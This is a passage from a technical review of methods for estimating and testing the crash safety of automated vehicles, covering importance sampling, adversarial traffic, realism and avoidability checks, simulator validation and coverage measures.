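2. The software adds up the criticality of each vehicle's manoeuvres and selects the vehicle with the highest total. If no total is above a threshold, which can be zero, all vehicles drive naturally.
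3. With probability ε, the selected vehicle draws its manoeuvre from the natural frequencies. Otherwise it draws one in proportion to criticality.
4. The software records the weight of the manoeuvre drawn.

Suppose a car in the next lane would cut in dangerously at one in 1,000 critical moments in real traffic and be harmless at the others. With ε at 0.5, it cuts in at about half of them in testing. A cut-in then has a weight of about 1/500, and staying in the lane has a weight of 2. A run with one of each has a total weight of about 2 × 1/500, or 1/250.

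Feng and colleagues ran 400-metre tests on two driving models, one rule-based and one trained by reinforcement learning. Their test software altered only 1.5 to 1.7% of the manoeuvres near the car under test. Reaching a 30% error took 87,400 tests for the rule-based model instead of 43.9 million, about 500 times fewer. For the trained model it took 23,200 instead of 141 million, about 6,000 times fewer. Both were simple decision-making models without cameras or other sensors.

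### Dense reinforcement learning

The 2021 method relies on a hand-built estimate of which manoeuvres are dangerous. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) replaced part of it with a neural network. At each critical moment, the network sets the probability that the selected vehicle makes its most dangerous manoeuvre.

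For each crash, the network gets a penalty that grows with the weight of the run. A large weight means that the test environment produces this kind of crash too rarely compared with how often it happens on the road, so the network learns to produce it more often. Minimising the sum of these penalties also minimises the variance of the estimated crash rate, which is the aim in importance sampling.

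Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at a simpler version of the task, in which the network only had to cause as many crashes as possible. Crashes were so rare that the uneventful driving obscured the little information they gave. Dense reinforcement learning discards the time steps at which no manoeuvre by another vehicle could plausibly matter and links the remaining ones. On the simpler task, it removed 80.5% of complete runs and 99.3% of all time steps, and the network then learned to cause crashes.

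The training could also miss some types of crash. If the network learns only from traffic that it controls, it can reduce its penalties by avoiding crashes with large weights, which then drop out of the estimate. In an experiment, a network trained this way underestimated the crash rate. Feng and colleagues avoided this by collecting all the training runs under a fixed rule, which used the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time at critical moments and natural behaviour otherwise.

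The paper became known for a speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times, and Mcity, the university's test centre, announced in *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) that AI could cut test miles by 99.99%. The lower end of the range comes from simulations of highways of various lengths and a German roundabout, where the speed-up was between about 900 and 2,400 times. The upper end comes from a real car driven on two test tracks with virtual traffic around it. The car needed 156 laps on one track and 117 on the other to reach a 30% error, compared with more than 20 million laps under natural traffic.

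With the full traffic model, the method would still have needed about 10,000 laps, which was too many for a university group, so the team used a simplified model on the tracks. The larger speed-up was therefore measured in less realistic traffic. The comparison also leaves out the training, which ran on 500 processor cores. However, the same trained environment worked without changes for a different driving model, with a speed-up of about 1,000, so a tester could train it once and use it for several systems.

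### What "unbiased" means

Feng and colleagues describe their estimates as unbiased, which both papers define as having the same average as estimates from the simulated natural traffic. This requires q(x) to be above zero for every situation that can occur in that traffic and lead to a crash. Mixing in natural behaviour with probability ε meets this condition.

Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. In the phantom-braking example, half of the tests were ordinary driving, so the condition held and the estimate was unbiased, but 996 of the 1,000 teams still reported half the true rate. In the 2023 experiments, Feng and colleagues checked for this problem by running about 234 million ordinary simulated tests alongside 3.15 million in the trained environment, and the crash rates agreed. A tester who needs importance sampling because ordinary tests take too long can't run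 that check.

The comparison is also with a simulation, and any error in the simulated traffic carries over fully into the estimate. The 2021 model assumes that all drivers choose their manoeuvres simultaneously and independently, based only on the current state of the traffic. But real drivers often react to the same hazard together, and a driver who is distracted now is likely to still be distracted a second later.

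Estimated crash rates also depend on the assumed distribution of driver behaviour. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) compares two models of how vehicles vary their acceleration. With a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), simulated crash rates were significantly below the real ones. With a shifted power law, which makes extreme accelerations more likely, they matched real rates for human-driven and automated vehicles within statistical error. Importance sampling would speed up the estimate but would not correct the error from the Gaussian assumption.

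### When the surrogate does not fit the car

To judge which manoeuvres are dangerous, the software must predict how the car under test will react. The car's behaviour is usually unknown, so testers use a surrogate, here a simple driving model that stands in for the car. If the surrogate is poor, the sampling favours the wrong situations, and the resulting estimate usually takes longer to settle and can miss crashes altogether.

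Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, showed this with simulated overtaking. When they built the environment from a surrogate that drove more cautiously than the car under test, the estimate failed to reach the true crash rate. The surrogate did not crash in some situations where the car did, so the test rarely produced them. Combining three equally weighted surrogates with normal, aggressive and conservative styles fixed this for all three cars tested.

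That protection makes testing less efficient, because some of the tests target the weaknesses of a surrogate that doesn't resemble the car. Yang and colleagues therefore ran 35,000 to 49,000 preliminary tests, compared the car's crashes with each surrogate's predictions, and adjusted the mixture. The table gives the average number of tests needed to reach a 30% error.

| Car under test | Natural traffic | Equal mixture | Adapted mixture |
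|---|---|---|---|
| Standard driving model | 123 million | 4.46 million | 2.78 million |
| Same model with other settings | 70.1 million | 1.94 million | 1.52 million |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 157 million | 5.74 million | 3.67 million |

Adapting the mixture reduced the number of tests by a further 22 to 38%. Overall, the number fell by a factor of 43 to 46, a much smaller reduction than in the highway experiments, though the scenarios differ. Conditions were favourable for the standard model because one of the three surrogates was identical to it. The method also requires that the surrogates together cover every situation from which the car could crash, and the tester can't verify this for an unfamiliar car.

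Another approach is to correct the results afterwards, without changing the tests. In the cut-in example, a tester might by chance draw 420 dangerous cut-ins in 810 tests instead of the expected 405. If the car crashed in 42 of them, the plain weighted estimate would be about 3.7% too high because of the extra dangerous cases. The tester knows the intended share was half, so they can remove this part of the error.

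Yang, Sun and colleagues (2022) apply the idea to several surrogates in *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates*. A control variate is a quantity with a known average that varies together with the result, such as the share of dangerous draws. They make one from each surrogate, use linear regression to estimate how strongly it is linked to the weighted crashes, and subtract the part of the result due to chance. Runs with different numbers of critical moments need separate regressions. In overtaking tests, this reduced the number of tests needed by a further factor of about ten. But the correction uses only crashes that the tests have already produced, so it doesn't help if they missed the phantom braking.

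*Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) is a more recent method that adapts the surrogate during testing.

### Traffic calibrated to real crashes

The Behavioral Safety Assessment, published in two parts in 2026 by a Michigan-led team, addresses the weakness in the traffic model by tying simulated drivers to actual crash statistics. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) start from the observation that even an accurate model of normal driving may not produce crashes at the right rate, because recordings contain so few of them.

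To simulate human error, every simulated driver has a small chance at each time step of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a while, which can lead to dangerous cut-ins, red-light running and crashes at roundabouts. The team then adjusts how often each kind of error occurs. For example, if the simulation produced two rear-end crashes per million miles and the records showed three, they could make the errors behind those crashes 1.5 times as common. Because one kind of error contributes to several types of crash, an optimisation program looks for the set of multipliers for the error rates, each between 0.5 and 2, that brings the rates of all crash types as close as possible to the records. The team repeats the simulation and adjustment until the figures settle.

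Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, report crash rates and types for a simulated copy of Mcity, the university's test track. The simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records for 2016 to 2021, and the mix of crash types was close to Ann Arbor's. Since the team adjusted the simulation to fit real crash frequencies, the match shows that the calibration worked. It is weaker evidence that the simulated drivers would react realistically to an automated car, because the crash records don't cover those reactions.

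The assessment has two tests. The Behavioral Competency Test is mostly a designed test set, with ranges based on recorded traffic. For cut-ins, the team extracted 11,701 cases from a public dataset, calculated how hard the car would have to brake in each possible case, and compared this with how hard human drivers brake. They left out cases that need almost no reaction and those where no driver could avoid a collision, then sampled the hardest remaining cases most densely.

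The system under test, the open-source automated driving system Autoware.Universe, passed 6 of the 14 competencies, including cut-ins and traffic lights. A single collision in any run means failing the competency, so Autoware failed unprotected left turns (7 collisions in 273 runs) as well as pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk (78 in 99). The team also ran ten cases on the track with a Tesla using its Full Self-Driving software, and the Tesla passed them all. Even if those cases had been chosen at random, ten passes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

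The Driving Intelligence Test combines search with real-world probabilities. In it, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated track among drivers whose behaviour the test software altered at critical moments. Autoware's estimated crash rate was 3.01 per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. An earlier version of the study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), reported the same rate, so the figure describes Autoware in 2025 or earlier.

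The laps also exposed faults that the team had not thought to test for. At a small roundabout, Autoware stopped and stayed stuck when another car edged in at one particular relative position. Its developers fixed this after the team reported it. Autoware also failed to slow for drivers who ignored its right of way, and it sometimes stopped in the middle of an intersection because its predictions did not account for red lights facing other cars.

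The result doesn't show how well the method would perform on a safer car. With a crash rate as high as Autoware's, plain sampling would have reached a 30% error in about 14,000 simulated miles. For a car as safe as a human driver, it would need about 14 million. Importance sampling would save the most simulated miles on such a car, but a missed crash type would also be hardest to notice. The team also gave Autoware the exact positions of other road users instead of simulated sensor data, so the estimate leaves out any crash that begins with the car failing to detect something.

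## Realism: whether a failure in the test could happen on the road

A failure in a simulated or staged test matters for safety only if something like it could happen in traffic. Researchers call this realism, but the word covers four separate questions:

- Physical possibility: could real vehicles and people move this way?
- Exposure: how often does the situation occur in traffic?
- Avoidability: could a competent driver have prevented the crash?
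- Fidelity: does the simulator reproduce the car, its sensors and its surroundings closely enough to give the right result?

A crash in a test can be realistic in some respects and not in others. If another car cuts in 3 m ahead at high speed and brakes to a stop, the crash is physically possible, but it is rare and probably no driver could avoid it. A pedestrian stepping out from behind a bus is common enough, and a careful driver can often stop in time, but the simulator could still give the wrong result if its simulated camera shows the pedestrian too early.

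| Question | Naturalistic data | Designed test sets | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical possibility | Yes for recorded movements, less certain at the edges of a fitted distribution | Only if constraints exclude impossible combinations | Only if the search limits how road users can move |
| Exposure | Yes, but poorly for rare cases | Only with weights from recorded traffic | Only with probabilities from recorded traffic |
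| Avoidability | Needs a check | Tester can filter the list before the first run | Needs a filter during or after the search |
| Fidelity | Depends on the simulator | Depends on the simulator | Depends on the simulator, and the search may favour its errors |

Replaying recorded traffic can produce crashes that would not happen on the road. If the car under test brakes earlier than the recorded driver did, the car behind still follows its recorded trajectory and may hit it, though a real driver would have slowed down. Adaptive search can also produce unrealistic crashes, because a fitness function that rewards crashes also rewards those caused by simulator errors. The search can then use its simulation runs on these errors.

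### Making adversarial traffic drive like people

In adversarial traffic, an algorithm controls one or more road users and tries to make the car under test crash. Without limits on their movements, they can behave in ways no driver would. In *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (2024), Hao, Cui and colleagues tried to prevent this with a model of human driving. They first trained one neural network to imitate recorded drivers and a second to tell the imitation from the recordings. They then used reinforcement learning to train an adversary, rewarding it for approaching and hitting the car under test, with a smaller reward for choosing actions similar to those of the human model.

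The adversary's reward for human-like driving had a weight of 0.02, so 50 time steps of perfectly human-like driving earned as much as the bonus for one crash. This adversary was compared with one that had no reward for human-like driving. Each version ran in 2,000 simulations, and the figures come mainly from US motorway data.

| Measure | Ordinary simulated traffic | Adversary without human model | Adversary with human model |
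|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration (m/s²) | −3.1 to 2.1 | −6.7 to 10.6 | −4.9 to 6.3 |
| Steering angle | −42° to 41° | −194° to 180° | −94° to 91° |
| Runs with a crash into the car under test | | 62.8% | 42.2% |
| Runs with a crash into another vehicle | | 9.1% | 5.8% |
| Lane changes | | 2,155 | 2,109 |

Hao and colleagues write that the unguided adversary made 45 times as many lane changes as the guided one, but their table lists 2,155 against 2,109, a difference of 2%. The ratio appears to be a mistake, and the lane-change counts are not evidence that the guided adversary drove more naturally.

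The types of crash are better evidence. Hao and colleagues sorted the crashes into ten types and judged three of them counter-intuitive, including rear-to-rear collisions and side-on impacts. The unguided adversary produced all three, and the guided one produced none. A tester could not apply the same list to intersections, because side-on impacts are ordinary accidents at real ones.

The human model reduced crashes with the car under test by a third. Some of that reduction is welcome because it includes implausible crashes, but the paper does not show how many plausible ones also disappeared. The 44% gain it reports is in a weighted score that favours naturalness, so it does not mean that the method found more failures. On a second dataset, from intersections, the same score rose by only 1%. If naturalness and danger had counted equally there, the unguided adversary would have scored higher,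 at 0.73 against 0.65, based on the reported rewards.

The guided adversary still moved in impossible ways, with steering angles of 90 degrees, while the front wheels of an ordinary car turn by perhaps 40. A reward for human-like driving discourages impossible movements but does not rule them out. Recordings also contain few extreme cases, such as drunk or wrong-way drivers, and a human model trained on them has the same gap. A strong preference for typical driving would therefore remove real dangers along with the artificial ones.

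Other methods set hard limits. In *KG-ASG* (2026), the search may choose only paths that satisfy constraints on roads, traffic signals and vehicle dynamics. One vehicle causes the main conflict, while supporting vehicles reduce the room the car under test has to escape but must not hit it. The crash may still be unavoidable even if every vehicle moves plausibly, because the other vehicles have blocked the car's escape routes.

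### Filtering out unavoidable crashes

The simplest filters use a formula. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) counts a crash as avoidable if, at any moment, the car had at least 5 m of free space to one side or a clear distance ahead longer than

v² / (2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres,

where v is its speed in m/s and 6.5 m/s² is the assumed hardest braking. At 25 m/s, the car needs 49.6 m. The formula leaves out reaction time, and one second of it would add 25 m. It also gives credit for space that existed before any danger appeared. A car with 60 m of open road ahead meets the condition even if another car cuts in 5 m in front of it a moment later. *Teach-to-Crash* itself describes the result as weak evidence of a fault that engineers could correct.

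A second approach is to check whether the car could have avoided the crash. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety with Collision Scenario Integration* (2025), which prepares crash scenarios for training driving software, groups driving paths into clusters and uses the centre of each cluster as a candidate manoeuvre. A simulator turns each candidate into a path the car could physically follow. If every path ends in a crash, the method discards the scenario. A short list of candidates can omit a manoeuvre that would have narrowly avoided the crash, so this filter may also discard some avoidable crashes.

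*SaFeR* (2026) applies the same idea while the scenario is still developing. It assigns −1 to any moment when the two vehicles are farther apart than a safety threshold and a penalty to any moment when they are closer. The value of a situation is the worst score that would still occur from then on with the best possible driving. A value of −1 means an escape exists, and the generator tries to keep the traffic within such situations. The exact value is hard to calculate, so *SaFeR* trains neural networks to estimate it, and an error in the estimate can allow a scenario in which the crash is unavoidable.

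The most direct check is to put a model driver in the same situation. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, do this in four steps:

1. Run the scenario until the system under test crashes.
2. Replay it with the other vehicle on exactly the same path.
3. Keep the car under test on its path too, but let a model of a careful driver control its speed.
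4. Count the crash as the system's failure only if the model driver avoids it.

Their main model driver comes from UN Regulation 157 on automated lane-keeping. It calculates two danger scores between 0 and 1. One measures whether the car could still stop if the other vehicle braked hard, and the other measures how close a collision already is. If only the stopping score is above zero, the driver applies that fraction of comfortable braking. If the collision score is also above zero, the driver brakes harder than is comfortable, up to the maximum. For example, if comfortable braking were 3 m/s² and the maximum 6 m/s², a stopping score of 0.5 alone would give 1.5 m/s², and a collision score of 0.5 would give 4.5 m/s². The driver starts braking after a reaction delay.

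Xiao and colleagues compared crashes from their own generator, CARS, with crashes from three others. They repeated the check with a Japanese model of a careful driver and with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for safe distances. The last column gives the average share of time in which the attacking vehicle exceeded their limits on acceleration, how abruptly acceleration changed, or sideways acceleration.

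| Generator | Avoided by UN model driver | Avoided by Japanese model | Avoided by safe-distance formulas | Time beyond motion limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% | 36.4% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% | 73.1% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% | 0.04% |

The UN model driver would have avoided about 7% of the crashes that STRIVE produced, so a raw crash count from STRIVE gives little information about the system under test. However, the motion limits allow no more than 7 m/s² of braking, which cars on dry roads can exceed. Some of the "infeasible" time may therefore be violent driving that a real car could manage.

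Avoidability and physical possibility also need separate checks. In a simplified version of CARS, the UN model driver avoided 45.2% of the crashes, but only a quarter of those avoidable crashes stayed within the motion limits throughout. About 11 in every 100 crashes were therefore both avoidable and physically possible, compared with about 86 for the full version.

The choice of model driver matters most in borderline cases. All three models avoided 73.8% of the CARS crashes and none avoided 2.2%, so for the remaining 24% the verdict depends on which model the tester picks. The verdict in the braking example with a 20 m gap also depends on the model, since a driver who reacts after one second avoids the crash and one who takes half a second longer does not. If the slower driver is the standard, a system that reacts just as slowly would not be faulted for crashing. Searching for any manoeuvre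 that could have avoided the crash sets a far stricter standard, because the search can use knowledge of what the other driver is about to do.

The model drivers in this study can only brake, so the check treats crashes that only steering would have prevented as unavoidable. That may be one reason the share of CARS crashes judged avoidable was lower at German roundabouts (57.5%) than on Chinese motorways (76.4%). The other vehicle also repeats its path regardless of what the model driver does, whereas a real driver might react. All the road users were vehicles, so the results do not extend to pedestrians or cyclists.

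### Learned simulators and world models

To make simulated traffic respond to the car under test instead of ignoring it, developers train neural networks on recordings to predict how each road user will react. A world model also generates the surroundings, often as video, and changes them according to what the car does. Testers can describe the scene they want in words, such as a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night.

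Zhou and colleagues warn that scenarios from language models can read well but contain movements no vehicle could make. They also found that existing reviews agree there are no standard measures of whether a generated scenario is valid.

*WM-Cov*, from August 2026, proposes a way to keep account of this. It sorts each generated run into one of six classes:

- a valid failure of the driving system
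- a valid dangerous event without a confirmed failure
- a valid safe run
- a duplicate of an earlier failure
- a run in which the requested conditions did not appear, such as a daytime scene in place of a rainy night
- an artefact, such as an emergency stop because a road in the simulator's map leads nowhere

The researchers first applied this to 1,219 events from TeraSim, a simulator that generates dangerous traffic. They classed 230 as valid failures, 299 as valid dangerous events and 690, or 57%, as artefacts. A tester who counted every alarm as a failure would have reported about five times the number of valid failures. The pool also contained exactly 230 collisions, and the other 989 events were cases of hard braking, so the valid failures may simply be the collisions. If so, the labels may depend largely on event type, and a collision with an implausible cause could pass as valid.

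When the researchers chose 100 events at random from this pool, they got 15 valid failures and 55 artefacts. The *WM-Cov* selection method chose 99 valid failures and no artefacts. But the method's score already penalises artefacts, so the result shows that it uses the labels well and does not test whether the labels are right. In a check of 141 events, the reviewers identified artefacts perfectly. Across all classes, exact agreement was only 41%, mainly because of disagreement over duplicates. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect), was 0.28.

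A separate experiment used an actual world model, DriveArena, in which one program moves the traffic and another generates the camera images. The researchers requested 360 runs, covering two driving systems, six descriptions of the scene, and lengths of 5 and 7.5 seconds. The simulator completed 304 of them (84%). With the driving system UniAD, it completed 84 of 90 runs at 5 seconds and 58 of 90 at 7.5 seconds. In one group of 15 runs, UniAD never responded. These numbers measure whether the requested tests took place, not whether the 304 completed runs contained valid failures or whether the images were realistic.

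### Checking the simulator against real cars

Simulator errors can hide failures that would happen on the road, or produce failures that would not. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) call the first problem false confidence and the second a false alarm in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies of the difference between simulation and reality. Earlier experiments found that only some simulated failures reappear on physical vehicles, and that different simulators can give different results for the same system.

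Validation usually means running matching tests in both settings. For example, *VP-AutoTest* (2025) compared vehicle paths on a platform that mixes real and virtual elements with paths from road tests, and found a strong correlation. But similar paths do not guarantee the same test result. In the braking example, the car that had half a metre to spare when the lead car braked at 4.4 m/s² would have crashed if it had reacted 0.05 seconds later. A simulator in which the car reacts that much too early would report a pass where the real car would crash.

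Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore want evidence for each link from a simulator's error to the car's behaviour and then to the test verdict. Few studies report even the measures this would need. The team sorted measures into four groups: sensors, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Only 61 of the 235 studies used measures from more than one group, and three used all four. Just 34 reported a safety outcome such as a crash rate.

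They recommend that researchers publish how often simulated and physical tests agree on passes and on failures separately, because overall agreement can hide important errors. Suppose 100 scenarios run in both settings. Both tests give a pass in 80 and a failure in 5, while the simulator misses 3 real failures and reports 12 false ones. Overall agreement is 85%, but the simulator misses 3 of the 8 real failures, and 12 of the 17 failures it reports are false.

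Track tests are expensive, so the tester can repeat only a sample of the simulated scenarios. If the vehicle passes 60 track tests chosen at random from the scenarios it passed in simulation, the tester can be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than 5% of all those scenarios on the track. *In the Driver's Seat* reports that engineers at several companies divide scenarios among simulation, tracks and public roads by weighing realism against cost and scale.

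Op den Camp and de Gelder want documented validation of the scenario database, the tools that select scenarios and estimate their probabilities, and the track equipment, as well as every model inside the simulator. Companies often provide this documentation for their own tools. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) reviewed five approaches to judging simulation models, including the EU's rules for automated vehicles, and found that they rely largely on self-reported information, with few ways to verify it independently. Outside suppliers may be unable to share the test data needed for a check.

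ISO/PAS 34506:2026, published on October 7, sets out a common procedure for qualifying virtual test environments (ISO, 2026). It is a Publicly Available Specification, which requires less consensus than a full international standard. It contains criteria for assessing a simulator both in open loop, where the driving software's actions do not affect what it receives next, and in closed loop, where they do. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, the assessment covers how the environment performs, how its developers built it, and how testers use it.

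The document does not cover validating individual sensor or vehicle models, or evaluating driving systems. Qualification would therefore support a claim about fidelity, but the tester would still have to show that a scenario is common enough to matter and that its crash was avoidable. The scheme can support evidence for approval under UN Regulation 185, the new global rules for automated driving, but does not replace the regulation's requirements.

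### Why search beyond realistic traffic

Researchers who do not limit a search to likely situations can argue that an unlikely failure may reveal a design fault that also affects ordinary driving. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues' search for conflicts between driver-assistance functions supports this. Its fitness function did not include how often a situation occurs in traffic, yet the search found faults that the company's engineers confirmed. A faulty rule for deciding which function controls the brakes could cause trouble in many situations besides the one that exposed it.

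The case for testing scenarios that nobody expects to see is strongest when the aim is to find faults. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that finding failures, comparing software versions, making a pass or fail decision and estimating risk on the road require different kinds of evidence.

A tester can also use a boundary search to check whether an unlikely failure extends to ordinary driving. The search moves the scenario towards common values until the failure disappears. If a crash found with the lead car braking at 8 m/s² still happens at 4.6 m/s², the fault also affects much gentler braking. If the crash disappears at 7.9 m/s², the fault may matter very little. The search takes a few extra runs per failure and requires a scenario with adjustable parameters.

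The check is harder for software based on neural networks. An adversary that steers at 90 degrees produces movements that no training data contain, and the network's error there may have no connection to its behaviour in normal traffic. Fixing such an error could make the car worse, for example by teaching it to brake for harmless movements nearby. Engineers also have to spend time investigating every implausible failure, which is a serious burden if more than half of the alarms are artefacts, as they were in the TeraSim events.

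## Coverage: what a tester can claim to have tested

A test set can consist entirely of realistic scenarios and still leave out most of what a car will meet. Testers describe how much they have included with a coverage figure, the share of some whole that the tests have reached. The figure means little until the tester says what the whole is, and researchers use at least four:

- Parameter combinations (t-way coverage): combinations of t values that appear in at least one test ÷ all possible combinations of t values.
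- Operational design domain: listed conditions, such as rain or a roundabout, that appear in at least one test ÷ all listed conditions.
- Recorded traffic, weighted by exposure: Σ p(x) over every situation x in the test set, where p(x) is the share of recorded cases that were of kind x.
- Failure region: failing combinations that the tests found ÷ all failing combinations.

### One example, four scores

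Suppose again that the car in the braking example crashes whenever the gap is 20 m or less and the lead car brakes at 6.4 m/s² or more, whatever the speeds. The car then fails in 600 of the 10,000 combinations. Suppose also that the operational design domain lists seven conditions (dry, rain, fog, day, night, straight road, bend), and that the 100 most common combinations make up 60% of recorded braking cases.

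The table compares three sets of 100 tests. The first is a pairwise covering array. The second contains the 100 most common combinations, made up of five speeds for the tested vehicle, five for the lead vehicle, two moderate gaps and two gentle decelerations. The third contains 100 crashes found by a search, with five speeds for each vehicle, the two shortest gaps and the two hardest decelerations.

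| Test set | Pairs of values | Listed conditions | Recorded traffic | Failure region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise array | 100% | 43% | about 1% | 1% |
| Commonest cases | 11.5% | 43% | 60% | 0% |
| Crashes from a search | 11.5% | 43% | close to 0% | 17% |

The last two sets have the same pairwise coverage, although one contains only ordinary driving and the other only crashes. All three cover 43% of the listed conditions because the example takes place on a dry, straight road by day. Running the full grid of 10,000 tests would not raise that figure.

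The scores also depend on how finely the tester divides each range. If the tester splits every range into 20 values instead of ten, any two parameters have 400 pairs of values, and the same 100 pairwise tests cover 25% of them. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) gives this arbitrariness as one reason why coverage has limited credibility as a signal to stop testing.

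### Choosing a coverage measure

In their review *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, de Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025) sort coverage measures by whether they are percentages and whether a tester can realistically reach 100%. Kilometres driven is not a percentage, because there is no upper limit. The area that Glasmacher and colleagues' ellipses cover is a percentage, but reaching 100% would take infinite data.

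A measure that can reach 100% makes it easier to decide when to stop, but reaching 100% may take very little testing. One method in the review divides the domain into logical scenarios and scores each continuous parameter separately. In the braking example, ten tests could include every value of every parameter and score 100%. A tester can also raise a domain score by leaving difficult conditions off the list.

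A low coverage score can also be harmless, because the list of conditions to cover might include combinations that no car will meet. De Gelder and colleagues give the example of rain inside a tunnel. They conclude that no single measure captures coverage and recommend using several that people can interpret separately.

Some researchers combine measures into one number instead. *WM-Cov* describes each run on six dimensions, including the driving conditions, the way vehicles interact and the type of failure, and calculates

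coverage = α × (weighted average over single dimensions) + (1 − α) × (coverage of pairs).

With α at 0.5, a test set that covers 90% of single categories and 30% of pairs scores 60%, the same as one that covers 60% of both. But the first set leaves 70% of pairs untested, and according to *WM-Cov*, driving failures are likely to arise from combinations of conditions.

Another approach measures coverage against rules for how a situation develops over time. *STADA* (2026) generates tests from such rules and checks which rules the tests have exercised. Earlier work measured coverage scene by scene.

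Exposure can also set the limits of what a tester needs to cover. UN Regulation 157 requires a system to avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Under one proposal in the review by de Gelder and colleagues, a parameter value is reasonably foreseeable if it lies in the range that covers 99% of recorded cases. Cars in the highD data met a cut-in about every 13 km. At least one cut-in in 100 would fall outside that range, or roughly one every 1,300 km. That is far too often for a tester to ignore if those cut-ins are also the dangerous ones.

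### Labelling recorded driving automatically

Measuring how much a collection of recordings covers requires labelling what happens in each one. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) automated this labelling for 90,000 scenes of 5 to 15 seconds from the fleet of Nuro, a US self-driving company. Their coverage list has 68 types of conflict from a US study of human driving, such as a car turning across another's path.

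The team first trained a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, on 8,000 labelled scenes. They used it to label another 80,000 scenes, then trained SCOUT, a much smaller network, on those labels. SCOUT works from numerical summaries of the sensor data that the car's software has already calculated, not from the video.

SCOUT takes 7.3 seconds to label a scene, compared with 69.4 seconds for the vision-language model and 10 to 15 minutes for a person. One graphics card could label all 90,000 scenes in about eight days with SCOUT or 72 days with the larger model. On 2,000 test scenes, SCOUT had an F1 score of 0.80 and the larger model 0.84, where F1 combines missed and false labels and 1 is perfect. The "human" labels used to calculate both scores came mostly from an automated tool that experts designed.

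Little can be learned about rare conflicts from these scores, because they average four broad groups instead of the 68 types. Errors also distort coverage most for rare types. If SCOUT wrongly reported a type in one scene in 10,000, a conflict that never occurred would appear about nine times in the collection, and the tester would count it as covered. A person would need to check the few scenes SCOUT assigns to each rare type, which takes little time.

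### Do searches cover the failure region?

A tester who wants to understand why a system fails needs examples from all parts of the failure region. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, measured how well two searches provide them. They call their measure Coverage Inverted Distance:

CID = (1/|Z|) × Σ d(z).

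Z is the set of all known failing inputs, |Z| is the number of them, and d(z) is the distance from failing input z to the nearest failure that the method found. A lower average distance means better coverage. Suppose a car fails at ten gaps, from 10 to 100 m in steps of 10. A search that finds the failures at 10, 20, 30 and 40 m has an average distance of 21 m. A method that finds only those at 30 and 80 m averages 12 m, so it covers the region better with half as many failures.

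The main system under test was an industrial automated valet parking system. In the simulation, a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle. The three parameters were the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the moment the pedestrian starts walking. To build Z, the researchers ran a grid of 25 values per parameter, or 15,625 simulations. Under three increasingly strict failure rules, 3.6%, 0.6% and 0.4% of the simulations failed.

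Both searches use Pareto ranking on two scores, the distance to the pedestrian and the car's speed at the closest moment. NSGA-II is a genetic algorithm. OMOPSO is a swarm method that moves a group of candidate tests through the parameter space, drawing each towards good results found so far. The researchers also ran a version of NSGA-II that adds diversity by rewarding tests unlike earlier ones and replacing some of the weakest with random tests. Each method had 2,000 simulations and ten repeats. The table gives the average CID.

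| Failure rule | NSGA-II | NSGA-II with added diversity | OMOPSO | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.231 | 0.153 | 0.106 | 0.073 |
| Medium | 0.338 | 0.243 | 0.326 | 0.171 |
| Strict | 0.438 | 0.313 | 0.451 | 0.272 |

Random testing had the best average under every rule. Its lead over plain NSGA-II was statistically significant under the lenient and medium rules but not under the strict one, and its lead over the diverse version was significant only under the lenient rule. On a second system, a neural network that classifies handwritten digits, random testing's lead over all three searches was statistically significant under every rule.

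Added diversity narrowed the gap between NSGA-II and random testing by an average of 52.1% across the two systems (about 61% for parking and 44% for digits).

However, NSGA-II found more failures. In one run under the lenient rule, it found 429 and random testing found 89, but NSGA-II's were clustered together. It also found its first failure sooner, after 1.5 to 4.5 iterations on average, depending on the rule, compared with 5 to 10 for random testing. A team that needs one failure to start debugging would prefer NSGA-II.

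### The geometric argument and its limits

Sorokin and colleagues explain the clustering with an argument about dimensions. On a chart that plots every possible parking test by distance to the pedestrian and speed, a failure rule such as "closer than this and faster than that" marks out an area. A Pareto search moves towards the tests that no other test beats on both scores, and these lie along one edge of that area. Because the edge is a line, tests placed along it leave the interior empty, however many there are. Similarly, in the parameter space, the failing inputs fill a volume and the unbeaten ones occupy at most a surface inside it.

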